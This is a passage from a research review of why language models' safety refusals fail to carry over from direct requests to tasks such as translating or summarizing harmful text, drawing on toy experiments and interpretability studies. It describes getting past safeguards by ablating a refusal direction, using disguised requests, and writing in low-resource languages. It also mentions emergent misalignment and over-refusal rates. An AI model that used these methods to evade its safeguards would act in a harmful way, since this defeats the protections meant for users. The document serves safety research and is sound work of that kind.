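| Task | Label, harmless material | Label, dangerous material | Material rule | How-to rule | Lenient policy | Strict policy |
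|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write it | Comply | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Translate it | None | None | Refuse | Comply | Comply | Refuse |
| Summarize it | None | None | Refuse | Comply | Comply | Refuse |
| Label its topic | None | None | Refuse | Comply | Comply | Comply |
| Infer the question | None | None | Refuse | Comply | Comply | Comply |
| Write a prompt for it | None | None | Refuse | Comply | Refuse | Refuse |

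The lenient policy roughly follows OpenAI's rule on supplied material, assuming that the prompt counts as help with something illicit. The strict policy is closer to that of Chu and colleagues, who count a harmful translation as a failure. Under the lenient policy, the material rule gives four wrong answers, all over-refusals, and the how-to rule gives one. Under the strict policy, the material rule gives two wrong answers and the how-to rule gives three. The total is five under both policies because the rules disagree on all five unlabelled tasks with dangerous material.

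There are 1,024 ways to fill in the ten blank combinations (two options for each), and all of them fit the safety data. Adding more direct requests rules out none of them. One example in which the model correctly labels the topic of a dangerous document would rule out half, including the material rule.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found a small version of this problem, in which refusal trained on questions transferred only partly to instructions asking for the same content. The researchers took 2,000 hostile questions with safe answers, mostly refusals, and rewrote each question as an instruction, changing "How do I…" to "Write a step-by-step guide to…", for example. They then mixed safety examples into 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, on the result. Training on the questions made the model safer, but it still complied with unsafe instructions more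 often than a model trained on the rewritten instructions or on an even mix of the two.

### An artificial language with two unseen tasks

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two reasons why it is hard to take this much further with real models: people often disagree about what counts as safe, and researchers can't fully control what a model sees in training. An artificial language avoids both problems.

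In a controlled experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about three million parameters. Each input has two task tokens and 15 to 25 symbols to transform. Each task token stands for a one-to-one mapping, which replaces each symbol with another and never gives two symbols the same replacement. The correct output is the result of applying one mapping to the symbols and then applying the other.

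A grammar generates the material by expanding a starting symbol in steps, much as a sentence divides into phrases and then words. The branch taken at the third step determines whether the material is mostly safe or mostly unsafe. Of the ten task tokens in the safety data, two are always safe, two are always unsafe, and six are safe only with mostly safe material. A learner that relied only on the material would therefore be right about 16 of the 20 pairings of a token with a type of material.

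The model first learns the grammar and all the mappings. Safety training then teaches it to keep following safe instructions but to answer unsafe ones with a string of identical "null" symbols, which stands for a refusal. The team compared three methods, each at two learning rates (how far the weights move at each step):

- *Supervised fine-tuning* has the model imitate the preferred answer.
- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely relative to a worse one, compared with the model before safety training.
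- *Unlearning* has the model imitate the preferred answer while also making the worse one less likely.

The main test uses two more task tokens that never appear in the safety data. Each stands for the same mapping as one of the ten tokens that do appear there. A model that had learned to refuse tasks based on what they do, rather than on the tokens that name them, should refuse these two as well.

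| Method and learning rate | Trained unsafe inputs: null score | Trained unsafe inputs: instruction score | Unseen task token: instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, higher | 99.9% | 5.0% | 98.5% |
| Unlearning, lower | 99.9% | 31.2% | 92.3% |
| DPO, higher | 99.6% | 11.8% | 96.1% |
| DPO, lower | 100% | 40.7% | 93.6% |
| Supervised, higher | 99.8% | 51.6% | 100% |
| Supervised, lower | 100% | 72.8% | 100% |

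All six versions were almost perfect at both refusing the trained unsafe inputs and carrying out the unseen tasks. For the trained inputs, however, the null score and the instruction score add up to more than 100%, so they can't both describe what the model writes on its own. The instruction score presumably measures whether the model picks the right next symbol when given the correct output so far. If so, the last column overstates how often the model would start an unseen task on its own. Comparing the two instruction scores is safer, and they still differ by 27 to 94 percentage points.

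This is in one way an easy test of transfer, because the unseen tokens do exactly what the trained tokens do. They resemble a direct request in an unfamiliar language more than an auxiliary task. Translating a document is a different operation from writing one, so there is less reason to expect refusal to transfer from writing to translation.

In another way, the test is unusually hard. English words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, which gives a model many chances to learn that they are related. Nothing in the artificial language rewards the model for noticing that two tokens share a mapping, so it may have stored the same mapping twice.

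### What safety training changed in the weights

Jain and colleagues also looked at how the model's weights changed. Let $W$ be a matrix of weights before safety training, $\Delta W$ the change that training makes, and $a$ the list of numbers, or activations, that enters the layer. After safety training, the layer computes

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \Delta W a$$

The *null space* of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zeros. The important one here belongs to $W$ with its rows and columns swapped, and it contains the output directions that the original weights never use. A simplified example with two numbers shows why that is useful:

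$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a safe input is represented as $(3, 0)$ and an unsafe one as $(3, 2)$. The original weights map both to $(3, 0)$, so later layers can't distinguish them. Adding $\Delta W$ leaves the safe output at $(3, 0)$ but changes the unsafe one to $(3, 2)$. The second number was always zero before, so later layers can use it as a signal to refuse. An unfamiliar unsafe input that is represented as $(3, 0)$ produces no signal.

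Something close to this happened in the last two blocks of the trained model. The change mostly wrote into directions that the original weights didn't use, much more so than when the model was fine-tuned only to follow instructions. It strongly affected unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones, so the two formed separate clusters. After DPO, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones.

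The team tested this account by scaling the weight change $\Delta W$ up and down. Scaling it up pushed the clusters further apart. For supervised fine-tuning, scaling it beyond full strength made the model's refusals harder to bypass while preserving its performance on safe inputs. This is good evidence that the weight change causes the refusals.

Unlike ordinary unsafe inputs, the inputs that escaped refusal were barely affected by the learned weight change $\Delta W$, and their activations were close to those of safe inputs. This fits mismatched generalization.

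But the team analysed only inputs that the model hadn't refused, and the clusters were clearest late in the network. A model's late activations are probably similar across the tasks it is about to carry out, so the similarity may partly reflect the fact that the model complied. An earlier layer could still have detected the harm.

### Checks on Llama 2 and Llama 3

To see whether the findings extend to real models, Jain and colleagues wrote about 50 short instructions that combined a task with a material. They used GPT-4 to expand these to 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions. They then compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

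The chat models separated safe and unsafe instructions into clusters. For Llama 2, the team also reports a comparison with the pretrained version, which didn't form these clusters. Fine-tuning changed Llama 2's weights mostly in directions that the pretrained weights didn't use, and it changed the activations for unsafe instructions more than those for safe ones.

These checks can't separate the effect of safety training from that of instruction tuning, because Meta never officially released a Llama 2 with instruction tuning but no safety training. The evidence on unseen tasks comes mainly from the artificial language, since for Llama the paper gives an example conversation instead of a measured rate.

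### When refusal spreads to another task

Refusal may have failed to pass from a trained token to another with the same mapping because the model handled the two tokens with different internal parts. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, using an even smaller model with two layers. The model learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, inferring which from four examples. They then trained it to refuse one of the two tasks.

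How far refusal spread depended on when each task appeared in pretraining. In models trained on both tasks equally often from the start, both tasks relied on the same part of the second layer. Refusal in these models spilled over to the permitted task early in fine-tuning, even though 10% of the fine-tuning examples demonstrated that task. Models trained mostly on one task at first and the other later developed largely separate pathways, and refusal spread much less.

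The team confirmed the difference by disabling the second layer's attention, which moves information between positions in the text. In models that had learned both tasks together, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copying the first symbol and 42.9% on copying the last. In the others, it fell to 2.1% on the first and stayed at 99.1% on the last. However, only 22 of the 100 models trained on both tasks equally learned them well enough to be included in the comparison, while all 100 of the others did.

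If large models work similarly, refusal should spread from writing to translating when the two tasks share much of their processing. This wouldn't always be welcome, because the model could equally start refusing to label a topic. Bruijns and colleagues treat the spread as over-refusal, which is accurate for their experiment.

### Safe behaviour may be harder to generalize

So far the explanation has been that safety training covers too few tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that there is a further problem, because the relationship between a task and the safe way to do it can be more complicated than the relationship between the task and any way to do it, safe or not. A learner would then need more help to generalize safety than ability, even if it behaved perfectly on every training task.

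They prove a version of this for a simple control problem. The state of a system, such as its position and speed, changes according to fixed linear equations. A controller chooses an action at each step, and the task sets the penalty for each deviation from the target. The ordinary controller gives the best average result, while the safe controller gives the best result under the worst disturbances within a set limit.

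The theorem compares how sharply each controller changes as the task changes. It uses the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input. Earlier theory suggests that a function with a high constant is harder to learn from examples, because nearby inputs can have very different answers. The theorem has the form

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\geq\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

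where $K_{\text{safe}}$ and $K_{\text{unsafe}}$ give the controller for each task. $A$ describes how the system moves by itself, $B$ how actions affect it, and $R$ how costly actions are. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the extremes of these three matrices line up.

The proof has three main assumptions. First, the system must settle quickly enough when left alone. Second, the matrices for its motion, actions and disturbances must be symmetric and must commute with one another and with $R$. Third, the extremes must line up in a way that meets a mild technical condition, which excludes some cases where the relevant entries are zero.

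The fraction has no upper limit, but when it is below one, the theorem doesn't show that the safe controller is harder to learn. With values from Slutzky and colleagues' simulations ($\|B\| = 0.5$, $\|R^{-1}\| = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$), the fraction is $0.243 / \|A\|$, which is about 4.9 when $\|A\|$ is 0.05 and 0.8 when $\|A\|$ is 0.3. In simulations the safe controller consistently had the higher constant, even where the guarantee failed or the assumptions didn't hold.

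A large fraction doesn't necessarily mean that safe control is especially erratic. As $\|A\|$ approaches zero, the system settles almost immediately by itself and the ordinary controller becomes nearly the same for every task, which can make the fraction huge.

### A quadcopter and a customer database

Slutzky and colleagues then tested the idea on messier problems. In each experiment, one student model copied a teacher that followed safety requirements, and another copied a teacher that ignored them.

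The first experiment used a simulated quadcopter flying to a target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another could withstand a push of up to a fifth of the aircraft's weight. The students trained on 30 targets and were tested on 10 new ones. In the second experiment, Llama 3.2 1B learned from GPT-5.2 to create and update customer records through a web browser. It trained on 24 tasks and was tested on 6 new ones. The safe teacher followed seven rules, such as warning the user before saving personal information or entering a phone number of the wrong length. The student never saw the rules and had to learn them from the teacher's actions.

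| Experiment | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands pushes | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer records | Ignores safety rules | 15.8% | 16.9% |

The quadcopter figures are squared differences between the student's and teacher's actions, relative to the size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. The customer-record figures are the share of actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's. On new tasks, the quadcopter students' error was about six to eight times higher when copying the safe teachers than when copying the unsafe one. With customer records, the ability to do the job transferred almost completely, but the safe way of doing it transferred much less well.

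The two students performed similarly on trained quadcopter targets partly because the team kept only runs in which both had fitted their training data almost perfectly. The quadcopter's inputs don't include the positions of the cubes, so the student could learn them only from the teacher's detours, and a new target may require a detour that no training flight made. As in the twelve-combination grid, the examples don't contain enough information to determine the right answer for cases outside the training data.

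The customer-record result has a different weakness: a student's correct warning counts as wrong if its wording differs from the safe teacher's. The safe demonstrations contain 324 more actions than the unsafe ones, about 12% of the safe total. If the student matched none of these extra actions on new tasks and did the rest as well as the unsafe student, its error would be about 27%, close to the 25.9% observed. The extra actions could therefore explain the whole gap between the two students, but the score doesn't distinguish warnings the student left out from those it reworded.

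None of these experiments involves refusing a request, so they support an explanation of narrow refusal only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because, under OpenAI's rule on supplied material, a tiny change in the task can reverse the right answer, and a function that changes this abruptly is hard to learn from scattered examples.

### What toy models can establish

In slides presenting their work, Jain and colleagues say that controlled experiments aim to help "generate plausible hypotheses". Their experiments with an artificial language go a little further, showing that standard training methods can produce nearly perfect refusal on familiar tasks and hardly any on unfamiliar tasks that do the same thing.

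A toy model can't show how often this happens in large models, where the evidence is mixed. Llama 2 7B usually refused even to label a harmful document's topic, so it looks much closer to the material rule. Qwen3 translated nearly all the harmful texts it received, so it looks closer to the how-to rule, at least for translation. The developers may have used different safety data, or similar data may have led the two models to different rules. People outside the companies can't tell which without seeing the training data.

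In large models, the effects of narrow fine-tuning can also spread far beyond the training examples. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on one narrow task makes a model behave badly across many unrelated subjects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), this occurs across model families and sizes, and researchers still disagree about why. Large models start fine-tuning with many associations from pretraining, which may carry a new habit much further than anything in a toy language could.

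### Whether scale or variety would close the gap

Making models larger probably isn't enough to make them robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that larger models weren't reliably more robust without explicit safety training. With such training, larger models learned more from each example and often generalized better to new threats.

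The case for more varied tasks is stronger. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), small models learned to rewrite strings of symbols according to instructions. They could follow new instructions once they had trained on enough different ones, even with few examples of each. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) reports similar experiments with the total fixed at a million examples. Models trained on fewer than 300 different rules never generalized to new ones, however many examples of each rule they had.

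The safety data in Jain and colleagues' experiment contained only ten task tokens, and refusal might have transferred if there had been hundreds. The figure of 300 comes from a different toy problem and doesn't show how many tasks real safety data needs, but it suggests that a developer would gain more from adding new tasks than from adding direct requests.

The choice of examples matters as well as their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares two sets of harmless data for use alongside harmful requests in safety training. Models refused many harmless requests when the set was about 22,000 general instructions, and far fewer when it was 248 harmless examples built from the phrases that tend to trigger refusal. In terms of the grid, a few labels where the competing rules disagree reduced unnecessary refusals more than thousands of labels where the rules already agreed.

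Variety may not always be enough. In one version of the control experiment, Slutzky and colleagues gave students 64,000 training tasks. Measured in the same way as the quadcopter results, the error on these tasks was 1.2 for the safe controller and 13.2 for the ordinary one. On new tasks, the errors were 1,266 and 14. The student fitted the safe controller better in training but failed to generalize to new tasks, although a different network or training method might have done better.

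In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) offer a way to measure such failures. They treat the intended behaviour as a large collection of requirements, each with its own data, error measure and threshold for acceptable performance. They ask how much worse a model trained on some of the requirements does on the rest. This separates the number of requirements from the number of examples per requirement, whereas a single count of safety examples mixes the two.

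Their simplest method tests a finished model on freshly drawn requirements. To estimate the gap to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8 \ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

new requirements, with $1/\epsilon$ examples of each (rounded up), and to run an equally large test on the training requirements. For a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 95% confidence, that means 3,506 new requirements with 10 examples each. Ten times as many examples of a single requirement would not substitute for the others.

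The guarantee depends on drawing the new requirements at random from the whole collection. For refusal, that would mean sampling from all the tasks people might ask a model to do with a harmful text, and no list of those tasks exists. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open the question of when a model trained on some requirements will satisfy others it was not trained on.

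## What measurements inside models show about harm and refusal

A model that translates a harmful text may have missed the harm, or detected it and carried on. Its written answer can't show which, so researchers try to find out by examining the numbers the model computes as it reads the prompt and writes its response. Most of this work uses direct requests, but it has produced fairly specific accounts of how a model gets from recognizing harm to refusing, and these accounts lead to different predictions about auxiliary tasks.

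### Finding a direction

At each layer, a model represents every token in the text as a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen3 4B, a small open model with 36 layers, each list has 2,560 numbers. Each list is a point in a 2,560-dimensional space, so researchers can test whether harmful and harmless prompts fall in different regions of that space.

The usual method compares two averages. Let $\mu_+$ be the mean activations over a set of prompts with some property, such as being harmful, and $\mu_-$ the mean over prompts without it, both at the same layer and token position. The direction is

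$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}$$

where dividing by the length of the difference gives $v$ a length of 1.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and two harmful prompts gave $(4, 5)$ and $(6, 7)$ while two harmless ones gave $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 2)$. The means are $(5, 6)$ and $(2, 2)$, and their difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. A prompt's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. The harmful mean scores $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 6 = 7.8$ and the harmless mean scores 2.8. A new prompt at $(4, 3)$ scores 4.8, which is slightly closer to the harmless mean's score.

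Researchers can also use the direction to change what the model does. *Steering* adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations. Adding $5v$ to the harmless mean moves it to $(5, 6)$, the harmful mean. *Ablation* subtracts the part of the activations that lies along $v$. It moves both means to $(0.32, -0.24)$, so later layers can no longer use this difference to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If either change alters the model's behaviour, the direction has a causal role in that behaviour.

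Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite.

The method picks up every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including unintended ones. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, point out that earlier work took its harmful prompts from one dataset and its harmless prompts from another, so the resulting direction may also reflect differences in style or subject. They instead built matched pairs of prompts that differ only in the task, such as requests for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock and one on drafting a weekly meal plan. Steering with directions from matched pairs changed refusal more than steering with directions from unrelated datasets. Most of the findings below use unmatched sets.

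### One direction that controls refusal

This research builds on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

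The ablation doesn't always eliminate refusals. When Maskey and colleagues repeated it on Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%.

More importantly, the direction that separates the two sets of prompts could track harm, refusal or a mixture of both. The sets differ in whether the prompts are harmful, but also in whether the model is about to refuse, because a safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful ones. This matters for auxiliary tasks because, if harm and refusal were a single signal, a model could never register the harm and comply anyway.

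### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the user's turn. Models refused much less often without these tokens, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms there, after the model has read the whole instruction. The team therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the full prompt.

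The model's mistakes are the informative cases because harm and refusal don't coincide in them. The team collected harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, then checked whether their activations were closer to those of harmful instructions it refused or harmless ones it accepted.

| Type of mistake | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the prompt |
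|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to harmful instructions | Closer to accepted instructions |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to harmless instructions | Closer to refused instructions |

Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The team computed a *harmfulness direction* at the first position and a *refusal direction* at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

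The forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises the objection that the later position might also track harm, and that the model might have misclassified these instructions by that point. The grouping alone can't rule this out. Steering harmless instructions along either direction also made models refuse, so tests on ordinary requests can't distinguish the two directions.

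Zhao and colleagues used a question to which a model that recognizes harm should answer "yes". After the user's prompt, they added text asking whether the prompt could cause harm and telling the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless prompt, such as one about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges the prompt, while the refusal direction produces refusals without changing that judgment.

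A reader of the forum post objected to the word "refusal" because the test's reported refusal rate was the share of "No" answers, and answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The reader argued that the result might therefore undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal at all. The authors confirmed that they had counted "No" answers. They replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, which may be to bring out words with a refusing sense rather than to make the model decline in any deeper way. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", expecting that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer something like "No".

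The objection weakens the refusal result more than the harmfulness result. Steering a harmless prompt along the refusal direction leaves the answer at "No", but a direction that simply favours the word "No" would do the same, so this outcome can't show that the model's judgment didn't change. In slides by Zhao and colleagues, steering a harmful prompt along the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". Taken literally, this would mean the model now judges a bomb request harmless, but a push towards negative words is a more plausible explanation. Steering along the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests but produces "Certainly" here, which a mere push towards refusing words would not do.

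A replication partly supports this finding. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steered two models along their harmfulness directions and changed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5 14B and 23% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result disappeared in a stricter test that matched steering strength and used random directions for comparison, so the replication's causal evidence comes only from Qwen.

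The division by position is also imperfect, because the last token of the prompt evidently holds more than a decision to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used a simple classifier on that token to sort harmful prompts into ten categories, such as harassment. The classifier scored 0.937, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It had already reached 0.903 at the first layer, so much of the information about the kind of harm probably comes directly from the words in the prompt.

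### A detector built from the harm signal

If a model represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it, a developer could still read that signal from the model's activations. Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, classifies a prompt by whether its activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless instructions. Overall, it performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained for this task. On harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard caught 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and the gap reflects Llama Guard's weakness on such requests as much as Latent Guard's strength.

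When the team fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models complied, but their harm signal barely changed. The team also found that some disguised requests weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal strong. This pattern fits competing objectives better than mismatched generalization, because the model still represents the request as harmful when it complies.

The harmfulness direction varied more across types of risk than the refusal direction did. A detector based on violent prompts might therefore do worse on prompts about fraud, and one based on short requests might do worse on long documents.

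### Harm that appears while the model is writing

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tracked the harmfulness and refusal signals into the response. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to find the directions. In Llama, the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and moved apart in the late layers, roughly 20 to 28, so whether harm and refusal look like one signal or two depends partly on the layer measured.

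The team then computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. They found the harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, and the refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers to the same prompts. In the late layers, the harm directions from prompts and answers were similar, as were the two refusal directions, but harm and refusal were nearly perpendicular.

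Disguised requests that succeeded fell into three groups. The first weakened the refusal signal in the prompt but left the harm signal intact, the second weakened the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and the third weakened both. Once the model began to answer, both signals were strong for the first two groups but only moderate for the third. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can detect harmful content as it writes it, even if it missed the harm in the prompt. They argue that by then the model has already committed to answering.

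A signal that separates harmful answers from harmless ones will naturally rise when the answer is harmful, so the rise may not reflect a judgment that the model could act on. The team also measured each group at the token where its signal peaked, which makes strong signals easier to find. The model answered some requests even though the refusal signal stayed active, which is hard to explain if that signal alone decides the outcome.

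The training method that gives *HARC* its name tries to make the two signals rise together. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activations at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity between those at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. The method penalizes the model by

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

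which is zero once both similarities reach a chosen level $m$. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies when either similarity is above zero. The same rule covers the start of the answer. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original.

| Model | Training | Average attack success | Refusal of harmless XSTest prompts |
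|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary refusal training, same prompts | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary refusal training, same prompts | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Attack success fell 4.67-fold on Llama and 4.75-fold on Qwen, and over-refusal on this benchmark also fell, an unusual combination for safety training. However, the comparison with ordinary training doesn't isolate the effect of the coupling, because ordinary training also lacked the term that keeps harmless answers close to the original.

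The gains were small for the kind of disguise that weakens both signals, whose success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that the method strengthens an existing harm signal and can't create one. All of these tests used disguised direct requests, so they don't show how HARC affects translating or summarizing. A model that refused whenever it detected harm might well refuse to label a dangerous document's topic, the same mistake that the material rule leads to.

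### What the refusal decision depends on

A model that recognizes harm may base its refusals on only part of what it recognizes. Reblitz-Richardson studied this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released versions from throughout its training. He found a group of directions that distinguish texts about moral matters from neutral texts. These directions formed during pretraining, and later training rotated them once but otherwise left them unchanged. The refusal direction was largely new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model. It also lay among the dimensions in which activations vary least. This resembles Jain and colleagues' finding that safety training writes into directions the original weights hardly use.

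The main experiment used 42 matched pairs of requests that called for opposite moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request in each pair into the other, and measured how far this moved the model's refusal signal and its moral-judgment signal. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of copying all the activations.

| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
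|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral directions kept changing the model's judgment but soon had no further effect on refusal. Copying the harm direction alone produced 33% of the full effect on refusal, at least as much as any set of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Olmo's refusals depend on a narrow harm cue and make little use of the broader moral information behind its judgments. Consistent with this, ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals in one test from 25% to zero, while the accuracy of moral judgments fell only from 75% to 73%.

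The evidence for this pattern is limited. With 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the contrast between judgment and refusal includes zero. The harm direction explains only a third of the effect on refusal, so something else in the activations must explain most of it. Olmo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a related test, although it rarely gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench. The requests here were presumably less blunt, and a study of refusal provides weaker evidence when the model rarely refuses.

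Results varied across other models. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, moral directions produced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction alone produced 59% of the effect on refusal. Ablating Llama's refusal direction also lowered the accuracy of its moral judgments from 75% to about 60%. Qwen2.5 7B fell between Llama and Olmo, but there were too few pairs to tell which it resembled more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b looked more like Olmo, but the evidence was only correlational. In the behavioural experiments, Meta's models were unusually reluctant to translate harmful texts. This could conceivably be because their refusal draws on more of the content, but no experiment has linked the two.

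### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

A model may also refuse because it lacks the information to answer or because the request is unclear. If these refusals share a mechanism with safety refusals, the refusal direction represents refusal in general, and harm is only one of several triggers.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared knowledge-based refusals with safety refusals. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set had a question about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, a request for something unsafe or private, and an answerable version of each. For each kind of refusal, they computed a direction from the refused prompts and their answerable versions. Across six models, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79.

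Classifiers transferred better from safety prompts to knowledge questions than the other way around. A classifier trained to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones also predicted which knowledge questions the model would decline, with 81% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge questions was only about 58% to 63% accurate on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason in later layers. They kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so the result applies to clear-cut refusals and may not hold for borderline ones.

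Itai and colleagues added ambiguity as a third cause, using questions with more than one answer, such as when the film *Casino Royale* came out. In Qwen3 4B, steering along the direction for any one cause also changed how often the model declined for the other two. This supports a shared component. Because the comparison used matched pairs, differences in style between datasets are an unlikely explanation.

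Other work suggests that refusal is too complex to describe with a single direction, even if one direction can control it effectively. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 types of refusal, with the safety-related directions closer to one another than to those for refusals based on lack of ability or unclear instructions. Steering along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five directions together failed to capture refusal in general contexts on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

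Because of the shared component, a refusal signal during an auxiliary task doesn't prove that the model detected harm. A model asked to translate a garbled or very long document might refuse partly because of uncertainty about whether it can complete the translation.

### Refusal in other languages

Translating a request changes its form but not its harm, so it is a fairly clean test of which signal fails to transfer. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

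The refusal direction carried over well across languages. Ablating a direction computed from English prompts sharply increased compliance in every language that already had robust refusals, and directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Adding a refusal direction reduced compliance, in many cases to zero. Adding the English direction reduced compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28% on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller effect than in most languages.

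The refusal mechanism therefore exists in most of these languages, and the weakness seems to come earlier, in how harmful prompts are separated from harmless ones. Activations for the two kinds of prompt formed well-separated clusters in English but less distinct ones in other languages. Harmful prompts that got an answer lay between the two clusters. Wang and colleagues conclude that poor separation weakens the refusal signal.

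However, their measure of separation doesn't track compliance closely. On Llama 3.1, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba (higher means better separation), yet the model was far less safe in Yoruba than in German. The researchers attribute this to Yoruba's harmful prompts forming a compact cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. They also measured separation at the layer where refusal arises, so the results can't show whether the model failed to detect harm in other languages or detected it but didn't pass that information to this layer.

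### A rival explanation from grammar

Sentences that ask for something harmful usually differ from harmless text in other ways too, such as grammar. For a 2026 experiment published on a forum, a single author wrote 20 sets of four sentences: a command and a statement about a harmful subject, and a matching command and statement about a neutral one. In one set, the commands asked for tutorials on making a bomb and a candle, and the statements described how people can make each from household materials.

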